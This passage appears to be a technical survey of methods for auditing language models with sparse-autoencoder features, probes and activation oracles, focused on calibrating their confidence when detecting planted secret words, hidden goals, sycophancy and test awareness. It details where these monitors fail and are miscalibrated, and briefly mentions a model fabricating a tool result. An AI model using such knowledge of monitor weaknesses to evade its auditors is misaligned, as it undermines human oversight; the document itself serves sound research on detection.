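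As with a probe's alarms, the labels and the activations must refer to the same unit of text. An SAE produces a value for every token, but people usually label whole passages. The auditor can take the highest activation in each passage, as Anthropic did, and use those values to estimate precision.

With a few hundred labels, Platt or isotonic scaling can replace the ranges with a curve from activation to probability, as for a probe. Neither method can separate the positive texts at zero activation from the negative texts, nearly all of which are also at zero. The labels describe only the text, so a precision of 75% for "deception" doesn't establish that the model was deceiving anyone.

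### Picking the best of thousands of features

So far the auditor has chosen the feature in advance, but people often run an SAE on two sets of transcripts and look for features that differ between them. With thousands of candidates, some will differ by chance. Suppose 10,000 features each fire at random on half of all texts, and an auditor tests them on ten positive and ten negative texts. About 13 features will classify at least 17 of the 20 texts correctly, but their accuracy on new texts will be about 50%.

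The simplest protection is to choose the feature on one set of labelled texts and measure its precision on another. This gives an honest figure for the chosen feature. It doesn't show how many of a long list of candidates are real, for which Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a statistical method called knockoffs. For every feature, the method generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but is made without looking at the labels. A penalised logistic regression then predicts the label from originals and copies together. The statistic for feature j compares the size of its weight β with that of its copy's weight β̃:

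Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, the original and the copy are interchangeable, and W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless features have W at or above t. The method selects all features with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

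This keeps the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of useless features among those selected, at or below q.

Enkhbayar applied the method to a 32,768-feature SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Knockoffs need more examples than features, so Enkhbayar tested only the 512 most active features. With q at 10%, the threshold was t = 0.158 and 129 features passed. Under the rule, at most 11 features can have had W at or below −0.158.

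The method limits the share of false positives to 10% on average over many repetitions. Enkhbayar reports one run with one random seed, so more than 10% of the 129 features could be false positives, contrary to what the paper states. The 10% is also approximate because it depends on how realistic the copies are, and they follow a normal distribution, while SAE features are never negative and usually zero. The results don't support the paper's conclusion that the other 75% of the tested features are noise, because a feature can also fail when the test is too weak to detect it or when another feature carries the same information. The test also keeps only the most active features, which leaves out the rare ones that an auditor would often be looking for.

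A feature can pass such a test and still be a poor detector. The feature with the highest W fired on 74% of the sentences. It evidently helps to predict sentiment in combination with other features, but a user would learn very little from seeing it fire alone.

Choosing features by their effect on the model can also mislead. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in some models one direction dominates the activations, and that the features whose removal has the largest effect are often the ones that reconstruct this direction. Many of them don't reappear after retraining the SAE from a different random initialization. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises a similar doubt about safety features. By its author's count, only 7 of the 22 listed for the 1-million-feature SAE had a counterpart in the list for the 34-million-feature SAE. The lists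 were probably incomplete, so this is weak evidence that the features themselves were missing.

### Features against plain probes

Since measuring a feature's precision requires labelled texts, an auditor could use the same texts to train a probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, mainly using activations from Gemma-2-9B. They picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The alternatives were a logistic probe on the activation itself and four other standard classifiers.

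To avoid the selection problem, they picked the method with the best validation AUROC for each task, measured it on test data, and checked whether including SAE classifiers among the options improved the test result. With plenty of balanced training data, the SAE classifier had the best validation AUROC on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Adding SAE classifiers also brought no average gain with anywhere from 2 to 1,024 training examples, or with positive shares from 5% to 95%, although SAE features might be expected to help most when data are poor, because they already resemble concepts. When the researchers flipped some of the training labels and compared the SAE classifier directly with the logistic probe, the SAE classifier did no better.

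The SAE classifiers also tended to do worse than the logistic probe when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in another language. This was partly because some selected features had nothing to do with the task. A classifier for the phrase "living room" used a feature for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the one of its eight features that a language model judged most relevant raised its AUROC by 0.024. The labels were useful here, since nobody can go through a probe's thousands of weights in this way. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found spurious correlations and faulty labels in their datasets with simple methods that don't need an SAE.

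Other comparisons gave similar results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Linear probes did better, so the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. In experiments on images, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports an F1 of 0.998 for a linear classifier on the original activations and at most 0.897 for combinations of SAE features, though the linear classifier had more supervision.

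*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes aren't a safe alternative, despite these results. When a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, the directions overlap, and a probe can fail on combinations of concepts that were missing from its training data. In the paper's toy example, the training data pair concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data pair concept 1 with concept 3. Even an SAE trained with the right answers failed on the new pair. Sparse coding, which searches for the best small set of directions separately for each activation, recovered the concepts. The SynthSAEBench results suggest caution about sparse coding, because the SAE design that chose its features by a step-by-step search reconstructed activations very well but learned poor features.

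A probe is therefore the better default for a property that the auditor can already name and label. A single feature chosen in advance still has the practical advantage that its direction is fixed, so all the labels can be used to measure its precision, whereas a probe needs some of them for training. An auditor who needs the labels to choose between features loses this advantage.

An SAE is still useful for finding properties that nobody thought to label, but the error rate of a feature is unknown until an auditor labels enough texts to estimate it. At that point the feature is another supervised detector, usually less accurate than a probe. The auditor can still use the feature to find examples for training a probe. But if every positive example is a text on which the feature fired, the probe may learn to miss the cases the feature misses, and a test set collected the same way won't reveal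 those errors.

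## Confidence from a single decoder pass: stated numbers, answer probabilities and candidate lists

With enough labeled examples, an auditor can turn a probe score or a feature activation into a probability. A decoder's answer is a sentence, so the auditor first needs a number to calibrate. The auditor can't get that number from the wording, because decoders usually phrase wrong answers as firmly as right ones.

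### Why wrong answers sound as sure as right ones

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) questioned an activation oracle about Qwen3-32B's activations while Qwen3-32B reasoned through problems. When asked whether the model was missing any information in a problem about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, the oracle answered that the model lacked the number of fish caught on the first day. For a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle described the model as considering the arrangements of the letters in "BANANA", and neither answer contained any sign of doubt.

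Many other answers were too vague to check. An AI judge classified 49.4% of 77 answers as vague or generic, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which fits most maths problems. In another test, Jakkli and colleagues gave the oracle activations from 54 short passages. Each passage was processed twice, once within a complete problem and once within a problem that lacked a key fact. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions of 53 of the 54 passages, and it reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems.

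Much of this comes from the training data. Karvonen and colleagues, who list a "lack of calibration" among their oracles' limitations, didn't train them to express doubt. Even when an activation doesn't contain the answer, the training target is still the answer, so replying "I can't tell" would always count as an error. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues add in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that many training questions about system prompts ask for details that are hard to retrieve from activations, which may teach the oracle to guess.

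The same training can still make the probabilities behind the answers informative because, as with a probe, the loss is lowest when the probability given to an answer matches how often that answer is right for similar activations. But an oracle that writes its most probable answer will write "Yes" at a probability of either 0.55 or 0.99. The argument from the loss covers only questions like those in the training data, so experiments have to show whether the probabilities are still useful in an audit.

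Jakkli and colleagues propose training oracles to admit uncertainty. Bauer and colleagues tried further training to reduce hallucination and vagueness, but the results were unstable, and their AI judge had trouble telling good answers from bad ones. For now, auditors have to get confidence estimates from oracles that haven't been trained to give them.

### Four methods on four oracles

Torrielli and colleagues compared four methods that don't require sampling many answers on the task in which an oracle names a secret word planted in the target model. Each cell below gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC, in that order, from 6,000 answers.

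| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, 0 to 100 | 41%, 0.582, 0.516 | 23%, 0.753, 0.404 | 22%, 0.783, 0.500 | 43%, 0.562, 0.531 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 41%, 0.425, 0.812 | 23%, 0.069, 0.778 | 22%, 0.181, 0.635 | 43%, 0.088, 0.813 |
| Probability of the answer word | 41%, 0.255, 0.840 | 23%, 0.131, 0.835 | 22%, 0.037, 0.666 | 43%, 0.151, 0.905 |
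| Forced choice from 20 words | 65%, 0.078, 0.940 | 53%, 0.080, 0.936 | 59%, 0.090, 0.922 | 55%, 0.131, 0.959 |

The first three rows have almost the same accuracy because those methods attach different confidences to the same written answers, while forced choice selects its own answer. Forced choice separates right answers from wrong ones best on every oracle, and stated numbers separate them worst. When Torrielli and colleagues randomly resampled the secret words, prompts and questions, forced choice had a higher AUROC than the answer's probability in at least 98% of resamples on every oracle.

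### Asking for a number or a label

Torrielli and colleagues got a stated number by letting the oracle write its answer, then asking, "On a scale of 0 to 100, how confident are you?" and dividing the reply by 100. The number was almost always high. For a copy of Qwen3.6-27B that was hiding the word "blue", the oracle's stated confidence was 100 out of 100 after both a right answer and a wrong one.

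Each oracle's ECE is therefore within 0.013 of its error rate, which is the ECE it would have if it always stated 100. On Qwen3.6-27B, the AUROC of 0.404 means that wrong answers tended to get higher numbers than right ones. Reversing the scale would raise the AUROC to 0.596 on that oracle but lower it to below 0.5 on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-27B. An auditor without labels wouldn't know whether a higher number meant an answer was more or less likely to be right.

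Stated confidence may be more useful in ordinary language models. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that isotonic regression lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. The paper takes this as evidence that stated confidence contains a good signal on the wrong scale, but the lower ECE alone doesn't show that, because rescaling a constant can also bring the ECE close to zero. Better evidence of a signal is that stated confidence helped predict when a model would decline to answer.

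In the label method, Torrielli and colleagues ask the oracle to reply with one of five labels, from "very low" to "very high". They insert each label in turn as the reply, compute its probability, and rescale the five probabilities to add up to 1. They use these probabilities rather than the label the oracle would write. Suppose "very high" is the most likely label for two answers, with a probability of 0.70 for one and 0.45 for the other. The oracle would write the same label for both, so only the probabilities distinguish them. In the experiment, "very high" was the most likely label on nearly every sample, but its probability still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well on three of the four oracles.

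Torrielli and colleagues attribute the difference to chat models' tendency to state high confidence regardless of the facts. Scoring all five labels recovers variation that this tendency hides in the written reply.

The label's probability is not reliably calibrated, though. Its ECE was 0.069 on Qwen3.6-27B and 0.088 on Gemma-3-27B, but 0.425 on Qwen3-8B. The ECE also depends heavily on the formula. Torrielli and colleagues tried adding the probabilities of "high" and "very high", and also averaging the labels as if they stood for 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. On Qwen3.6-27B, these alternatives ranked answers slightly better than "very high" alone, but their ECEs were 0.256 and 0.329. The probability of writing "very high" need not equal the probability of being right, so the low ECEs on two oracles may be luck.

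Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" by default. On a test for sycophancy, in which a model adapts its answer to please the user, the original oracle's written answers were right 50% of the time, but its score for "Yes" minus its score for "No" had an AUROC of 0.83. For example, if this difference is typically −1 in sycophantic cases and −4 in honest ones, the oracle writes "No" in both, but a cut-off at −2.5, which has to be found using labelled cases, separates them.

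Bauer and colleagues use this to explain why Jakkli and colleagues found oracles close to chance at detecting sycophancy. It may be only part of the explanation, since Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUROCs, which were at most 0.60. But their comparison used only 20 prompts, so an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.13.

### The probability of the answer

The third method multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that make up the answer word. If the word consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the confidence is 0.54. The method requires only one generation, with no labels or list of possible answers.

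Torrielli and colleagues expected this confidence to be too low because an answer can take several forms. If the oracle gives 0.5 to "moon", 0.2 to "Moon" and 0.1 to "The moon", its total probability for that answer is 0.8, but the method counts only the form the oracle wrote. The confidence was indeed too low on both Qwen oracles. It can also be too high, because the calculation leaves out any tokens before the answer word. An oracle may spread its probability over many possible openings, yet give the answer word a probability near 1 once the rest of the sentence is written.

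The answer's probability is a good way to decide which answers to check first, with AUROCs of 0.835 to 0.905 on three oracles. It also tended to be lower for words that the oracle had copied from a prompt than for right answers. The exception is Gemma-2-9B, where the method has its lowest ECE but also its lowest AUROC. Most of that oracle's answers were wrong and had suitably low probabilities, but the probabilities of its right answers were not clearly higher.

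### Choosing from a list

For forced choice, Torrielli and colleagues inserted each of the 20 candidate words as the oracle's answer and added up the log-probabilities of its tokens. They then converted these totals to probabilities and divided by their sum. Suppose there are only three candidates:

| Candidate | Log-probability | Probability | Share of the list's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| moon | −2 | 0.135 | 84% |
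| snow | −4 | 0.018 | 11% |
| ship | −5 | 0.007 | 4% |
| Total | | 0.160 | |

The method returns "moon" with a confidence of 84%, although the oracle would write "moon" less than 14% of the time. Most of the oracle's probability is on text outside the candidate list.

In the experiment, much of that probability was on generic words. Between 98% and 100% of the wrong written answers contained none of the 20 candidates. The oracle instead wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", or on Qwen3.6-27B sometimes nothing. On these samples, forced choice picked the secret word in 32% to 48% of cases, depending on the oracle, compared with 5% for guessing, so the oracle had often extracted some information about the word from the activations without naming it.

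Torrielli and colleagues explain this with surface form competition, an effect described in *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021). A language model divides a fixed amount of probability among all possible strings, so a higher probability for one leaves less for the others. When asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, a model may give so much probability to "Bathtub" that little is left for "Whirlpool bath", the right option on the list. Similarly, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

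"Secret" isn't another name for the moon, so it doesn't compete with "moon" in the way that "Bathtub" competes with "Whirlpool bath". Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, define surface form competition more narrowly, as the probability that goes to an option's synonyms instead of the option itself. Under that definition, most of the gain from forced choice on the secret-word task comes from ruling out replies that don't answer the question, rather than from reducing surface form competition. Some of these replies repeat words from the question, "What is the secret word in this text?", so rewording it might also reduce them.

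Forced choice can leave real synonyms out of the count. Wiegreffe and colleagues give a simple test for whether this could change the choice. It can't if

1 − (total probability of the list) < (probability of the best option) − (probability of the second best)

If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, the remaining 0.10 is outside the list. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be 0.45, still less than the 0.55 for "whirlpool bath". The three-word example above fails the test because the probability outside the list, 0.840, is larger than the 0.117 gap between "moon" and "snow".

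Forced choice also got some answers wrong that the oracle had written correctly. On Gemma-3-27B, written answers were right 43% of the time, and forced choice found the word in about 32% of the remaining cases. If it had also kept every correct written answer, its accuracy would have been about 61%, but it was 55%. So in about 6% of all samples, the written answer was right and forced choice was wrong. One possible reason is that some oracles name the word in the middle of a sentence, while forced choice scores it as the start of the answer.

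Scoring a list doesn't help much when the oracle can't read the property. Donnelly and colleagues asked an oracle whether the target model believed it was in "evaluation" or "deployment", and used the difference between the two words' scores to predict the model's hidden marker for test awareness. They tried both orders of the options because language models can favour an option for its position. The best version had a median AUROC of 0.632 across four benchmarks, which is optimistic because they chose that version by its results on the same benchmarks. The best result from the same model without its oracle training was 0.580.

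The evidence from other tasks is thin. Jakkli and colleagues gave their oracle four possible reasons for a change of direction in the model's reasoning, and it picked the right one 66% of the time. A language model that saw only the text at that point scored 47%. With 15 questions, the difference is about three answers. In another test, the oracle had to predict the results of arithmetic problems, and it wrote "the number 10" when the answers were as different as −8369 and 138. They note that the right number might still have ranked high among the oracle's possible answers, but they didn't test this rigorously. Scoring the right number against a list of others would be one way to do so.

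### Rescaling with labelled secrets

With labelled answers, an auditor can rescale a decoder's confidence by the methods used for probes. Torrielli and colleagues fitted the rescaling on two different splits of the samples. One was a random split into halves for fitting and testing, so every secret word appeared in both. The other used ten words for fitting and the remaining ten for testing. The table shows the ECE on the test half after Platt scaling, first for the random split and then for the split by word.

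| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.009, 0.219 | 0.017, 0.035 | 0.013, 0.139 | 0.009, 0.110 |
| Label "very high" | 0.026, 0.152 | 0.041, 0.057 | 0.030, 0.128 | 0.024, 0.085 |
| Answer word | 0.018, 0.128 | 0.030, 0.030 | 0.026, 0.101 | 0.021, 0.040 |
| Forced choice | 0.016, 0.040 | 0.024, 0.036 | 0.019, 0.097 | 0.012, 0.016 |

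Under the random division, even the nearly useless stated number gets an ECE below 0.02, because the rescaling fits only the oracle's overall accuracy and gives every answer about that confidence.

This fails on new words because some words are much harder to read than others. For the stated number on Qwen3-8B, the ECE before rescaling was 0.691 on the ten test words, so the oracle was right on about 31% of those samples. Its accuracy on all twenty words was 41%, so it must have been about 52% on the ten words used for fitting. The rescaling therefore assigned roughly 52% confidence to answers that were right about 31% of the time. This 21-point gap accounts for nearly all of the measured error of 0.219.

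That division was unlucky. Accuracy varies so much between the words that two random groups of ten would typically differ by about 9 points on this oracle. Torrielli and colleagues used a single division by word, so the exact figures in the table depend heavily on which words fell on each side.

Forced choice had the lowest error on new words on three of the four oracles. On the fourth, Qwen3.6-27B, the answer word's probability did slightly better. If a confidence separates right from wrong answers, it can fall when a word is hard to read, so its calibration depends less on the average difficulty of the words used for fitting. But on Gemma-2-9B, rescaling the answer word's probability increased its ECE on new words from 0.072 to 0.101. All twenty secrets are common English words planted in the same way. A real hidden goal would differ from them far more than they differ from each other,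 so a rescaling fitted on them will probably transfer less well to a real goal than to new planted words.

### When the right answer is not on the list

Forced choice always returns one of the candidates, and the confidences always add up to 100%. In the three-word example, suppose the secret is "gold", which the auditor didn't think to include, and that its log-probability is −1. The method reports "moon" with 84% confidence. If "gold" were on the list, it would get 70% and "moon" would drop to 26%. The 84% is the probability of "moon" assuming that one of the three listed words is right. In Torrielli and colleagues' experiment the list always contained the secret word, so the AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96 apply only to that case.

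An auditor can get a partial warning from the list's total probability before normalisation, which Wiegreffe and colleagues propose as a separate measure. Log-probabilities of −12, −14 and −15 normalise to the same 84%, 11% and 4% as −2, −4 and −5, but their total is 0.0007% instead of 16%. A tiny total suggests that the oracle would generate something outside the list, but it doesn't prove that the right answer is missing, because the oracle may assign more probability to a generic word or to an opening phrase such as "The secret word is".

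A high total probability on the listed candidates doesn't guarantee accuracy either. When Wiegreffe and colleagues showed ordinary language models the options in the prompt, the models put much more of their probability on those options, but some became less accurate. Adding "none of these" as a candidate has a similar weakness, because nothing in the oracle's training connects that phrase with a missing answer.

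Hypotheses about a model's goals usually need more than one word, and their scores are harder to compare because each extra token lowers the total log-probability. A ten-token description with a probability of 0.5 per token scores −6.9, while a three-token description with 0.3 per token scores −3.6 and ranks higher. Averaging over tokens removes the advantage of being short. Holtzman and colleagues prefer to divide an option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:", which corrects for options that are rare in any context. This raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33% to 58% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 74% to 63% on the easier questions in another set, ARC. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the correction generally reduces accuracy for models that benefit from seeing the options in the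 prompt.

The natural baseline for an oracle's candidate probability is the same candidate's probability with no activations injected. Comparing the two would show how much of the score comes from the target model and how much from the oracle's own expectations. Those expectations can't produce more than 5% accuracy in the secret-word task, but they can dominate in other tasks. Jakkli and colleagues asked oracles whether Qwen was concealing facts about three topics politically sensitive in China. The oracle detected censorship in 5 of 9 answers with activations and in 7 of 9 without them. A later version of the work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends this comparison as a standard check.

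On the secret-word task, an auditor who built a candidate list from the oracle's own answers would often leave out the right word. In 44% to 64% of samples, depending on the oracle, none of twenty answers named it. Forced choice still found the word in 23% to 30% of those samples, but only because the researchers had included it among the candidates.

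## Confidence from repeated decoder answers

The probability of an answer word covers only the exact form that the oracle wrote. The auditor can instead ask the same question k times with some randomness and group the answers by meaning, so that "moon", "Moon" and "The moon" count as the same answer. The auditor then reports the largest group and its share of the k answers, called the agreement rate.

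Suppose an oracle answers a question about a secret word 20 times. Fourteen answers name the moon, three "night", two "secret" and one "star". The reading is "moon", with an agreement rate of 14/20 = 0.70. Its standard error is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 20) ≈ 0.10

so a second batch of 20 answers could easily give 0.6 or 0.8. Halving the error would take 80 answers. This error concerns only how often the oracle would repeat "moon". It takes labelled cases to find out whether answers with an agreement rate of 0.70 are right 70% of the time.

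Torrielli and colleagues tested this method on the secret-word task with 20 answers per sample. Two answers about "blue" both had a stated confidence of 100, but the agreement rate was 0.75 for the right one and 0.10 for the wrong one.

Using fewer answers makes the agreement rate too high. With three answers, the largest group always has at least a third of them, even if the oracle is guessing among hundreds of words. When Torrielli and colleagues used the first three answers on Qwen3-8B, the ECE was 0.240. It fell to 0.069 with ten answers and 0.057 with twenty, while the AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.84. Ten answers also gave most of the improvement on the other oracles, although the ECE on Gemma-2-9B still fell from 0.101 to 0.054 between ten and twenty.

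### Why temperature decides the calibration

The randomness of the answers depends on the sampling temperature T. For a one-token answer, sampling at temperature T raises each answer's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose an oracle's own probabilities for three answers are 50%, 30% and 20%:

| Temperature | "moon" | "star" | "night" |
|---|---|---|---|
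| 0.3 | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 2.0 | 42% | 32% | 26% |

At T = 1, the oracle samples answers according to its own probabilities, so the agreement rate estimates the total probability of an answer over all its wordings. This probability should roughly match how often the answer is right on questions like those in the oracle's training data, because training rewards that match. At temperatures near zero, the oracle writes "moon" every time, so the agreement rate is 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, and is as uninformative as a stated confidence of 100.

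The secret-word task differs from the training data, so T = 1 may not be the best choice. Each cell below gives the ECE and AUROC that Torrielli and colleagues measured with twenty answers.

| Temperature | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.334, 0.784 | 0.479, 0.837 | 0.613, 0.617 | 0.453, 0.743 |
| 0.7 | 0.097, 0.830 | 0.218, 0.863 | 0.338, 0.689 | 0.260, 0.880 |
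| 1.0 | 0.057, 0.829 | 0.147, 0.851 | 0.177, 0.724 | 0.134, 0.887 |
| 1.3 | 0.076, 0.823 | 0.125, 0.837 | 0.079, 0.722 | 0.117, 0.876 |
| 1.5 | 0.083, 0.824 | 0.103, 0.812 | 0.054, 0.748 | 0.131, 0.864 |
| 1.75 | not run | 0.097, 0.801 | 0.040, 0.743 | not run |
| 2.0 | not run | 0.077, 0.770 | 0.050, 0.738 | not run |

For the Qwen3-8B oracle, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the ECE from 0.33 to 0.06 but raised the AUROC only from 0.78 to 0.83. Calibration was best at a temperature of 1.0 for this oracle, 1.3 for Gemma-3-27B, 1.75 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.0 for Qwen3.6-27B. The other three oracles were therefore overconfident at a temperature of 1.0, giving their top answers more probability than their accuracy justified.

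A higher temperature also makes the answers worse. Raising T from 1.0 to 2.0 on Qwen3.6-27B halved the ECE, but accuracy fell from 22.5% to 17.2% and AUROC from 0.851 to 0.770. For an auditor who checks the most confident answers first, T = 1.0 is the better of the two settings.

Torrielli and colleagues choose the temperature at which the average agreement rate equals the accuracy on a few secret words whose answers they know. If agreement averages 0.40 and 22% of the answers are right, the temperature is too low. They conclude that five labelled words are enough. On Gemma-3-27B, using five words gave an average ECE of 0.124 on the remaining words, compared with 0.135 at T = 1.0 and 0.117 at the best temperature. But on Qwen3-8B, where T = 1.0 was already best, using five words raised the ECE from about 0.06 to 0.075. Accuracy varies so much between words on this oracle that the accuracy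 on five random words typically differs from that on the other fifteen by about 11 percentage points. The method also matches only the averages, so the agreement rate can still be too high for some words and too low for others.

Another option is to keep T = 1.0 and correct the agreement rate afterwards, as for a probe score. This leaves the answers and their ranking unchanged. Torrielli and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on ten secret words and tested it on the other ten:

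| Oracle | ECE at T = 1.0 | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.061 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.145 | 0.012 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.225 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.123 | 0.035 |

On Qwen3.6-27B, the result is better than at any temperature tested. But as with the other methods, the figures depend on a single split of the words.

Sampling twenty answers takes about twenty times as much compute as sampling one, and mostly improves calibration. At T = 1.0, the agreement rate had a higher AUROC than the answer word's probability on two oracles and a lower one on the other two. Its highest ECE on any oracle was 0.177, compared with 0.255 for the answer word's probability, so agreement at T = 1.0 is the safer choice for an auditor who needs a probability and has no labelled cases. If the auditor only needs to decide which answers to check first, the answer word's probability from a single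 answer works about as well on most oracles.

### Keeping only the answers that recur

Bauer and colleagues sample ten answers at temperature 1 and keep the reading only if at least eight agree. On the secret-word task, this filter raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but kept only 19.4% of the cases.

These figures imply that the filter discards about 60% of the right answers. Before filtering, 47% of all cases had right answers, and the right answers that the filter keeps make up 0.194 × 0.943 = 18% of all cases. Roughly a third of the answers it discards are right. This loss is acceptable when following up a false lead takes a lot of work and the auditor has many activations to try. But a missing answer is a poor basis for declaring a model free of hidden goals, because it usually means only that the oracle was inconsistent.

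Bauer and colleagues recommend the filter to reduce hallucination, which in this test means naming the wrong word. They also report less hallucination and vagueness in open-ended answers, but this comes from changes to the oracle's training and inputs, not from the filter. They trained the oracle on questions about what the target model would go on to write in its reasoning, gave it activations from five neighbouring layers, and added those activations at double strength. Doubling the strength raised the score for avoiding hallucination from 79% to 85%. All the changes combined raised the score for specific answers from 0.076 to 0.205, on a scale where chance is 0.

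Filtering by agreement could make the remaining answers vaguer. An oracle can give the same generic answer every time without reading much from the activations. Specific answers can vary in more ways, so they are more likely to fall below the threshold. An auditor who uses this filter should also check whether the remaining answers would fit other transcripts equally well.

### Grouping whole sentences

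Torrielli and colleagues can easily group answers about secret words because they know the twenty possible words. If an answer contains none of them, they group it by its first word, so two unrelated sentences that both begin with "The" count as agreeing. The published agreement rates therefore depend partly on a list of possible words that an auditor may not have.

Answers that are sentences are usually grouped by mutual entailment, which means two answers belong together if each follows from the other. "The model made a sign error in the last step" entails "The model made a mistake", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the two answers go into separate groups. Another language model usually judges entailment. Ten answers can require up to 90 judgments, because each of the 45 pairs has to be checked in both directions.

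Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), whom Torrielli and colleagues cite for the idea of counting answers by meaning, combine the groups into a measure called semantic entropy. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose an auditor asks a decoder ten times why a model is about to change its approach. Six answers mention a sign error, three a misread question and one a wrong unit. The agreement rate is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.90. If the last four answers had all given different reasons, the agreement rate would still be 0.6, but the entropy would rise to 1.23 because the disagreement would be spread across four alternatives instead of mostly concentrated in one. The entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree and 2.30 when no two do.

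An auditor needs labelled cases to convert entropy into a probability that an answer is right. The judge's mistakes also affect the entropy. If the judge treats a sign error and a general mistake as the same answer, the entropy falls and the oracle looks more certain than it is. Long answers make the oracle look less certain than it is, because two explanations with five claims each entail each other only if all five claims match. Most long answers therefore end up in separate groups, even when they all contain the claim the auditor cares about.

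It is unclear how well semantic entropy would work for oracles. Torrielli et al. and Bauer et al. report agreement results only for single secret words, where grouping the answers takes little judgement and right answers are easy to recognise.

### Changing the question, the layer or the token

Repeated sampling reuses the same question and the same activations, so it can't reveal an error that comes from either. An auditor can look for such errors by varying the question or the activations.

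Bauer and colleagues report that asking an oracle "Is this response somewhat sycophantic?" instead of "Is this sycophantic?" can easily change its accuracy by 20 percentage points. The AUROC of the difference between its "Yes" and "No" scores stays fairly stable, so rewording mainly shifts how readily the oracle answers yes, without much effect on how it ranks the cases. Averaging written answers over several wordings would reduce this problem, but fitting a separate cut-off for each wording would address it more directly.

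Open questions can fail more completely. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model nearly always recommends walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. Jo then gave an oracle the activations from the point where the model writes this recommendation, so the right reading was known. The activations were the same for every question:

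| Question to the oracle | Read "walk" |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

With 16 cases, the difference between 7 and 11 could be chance, but the difference between 2 and 11 is unlikely to be. Taking a majority vote over five separate tokens didn't fix the poor results on the question about what answer the model would give. In 10 of the 16 cases, at least four of the five readings gave no answer, so they agreed closely without providing anything useful.

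Jo recommends trying each wording on a case with a known answer before interpreting a negative result. The same check is useful before pooling wordings, since a question the oracle can't answer will only weaken the pooled result. If the question lists options, the auditor should also reverse their order and average the scores from the two orders, as Donnelly and colleagues did.

Disagreement between layers is harder to interpret, because a fact may be readable in only some of them. Torrielli and colleagues used oracles trained at three depths (25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model), but the secret word was readable only at 75% on Qwen3.6-27B and only at 25% on Gemma-2-9B. On either model, a vote over all three layers would give two votes to layers where the oracle mostly fails. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that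 the best layer can also depend on the secret. For six secret words, including "snow" and "ship", their NLA recovered the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the only layer it was trained on.

The agreement an auditor should expect between explanations of different tokens depends on what they are looking for. In the explanations from Bazzani and Mossing's NLA, the secret word appears far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else, so a secret that appears in the explanation of one token but not in those of the next fifty may still be right. Bazzani and Mossing also tested cases in which the model had made up a result because a tool was broken. Explanations were about equally likely to mention the made-up result at any token within the made-up text, so an isolated mention there would be more suspicious.

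Giving the oracle several activations in a single question can work better than asking about each one separately. Bauer and colleagues found that hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of activations supplied. When they asked why a model was about to abandon its line of reasoning, the original oracle's answers scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with those of the last 50 tokens. On the secret-word task, however, Karvonen and colleagues got noticeably better results from the single token that opens the assistant's turn than from the whole prompt.

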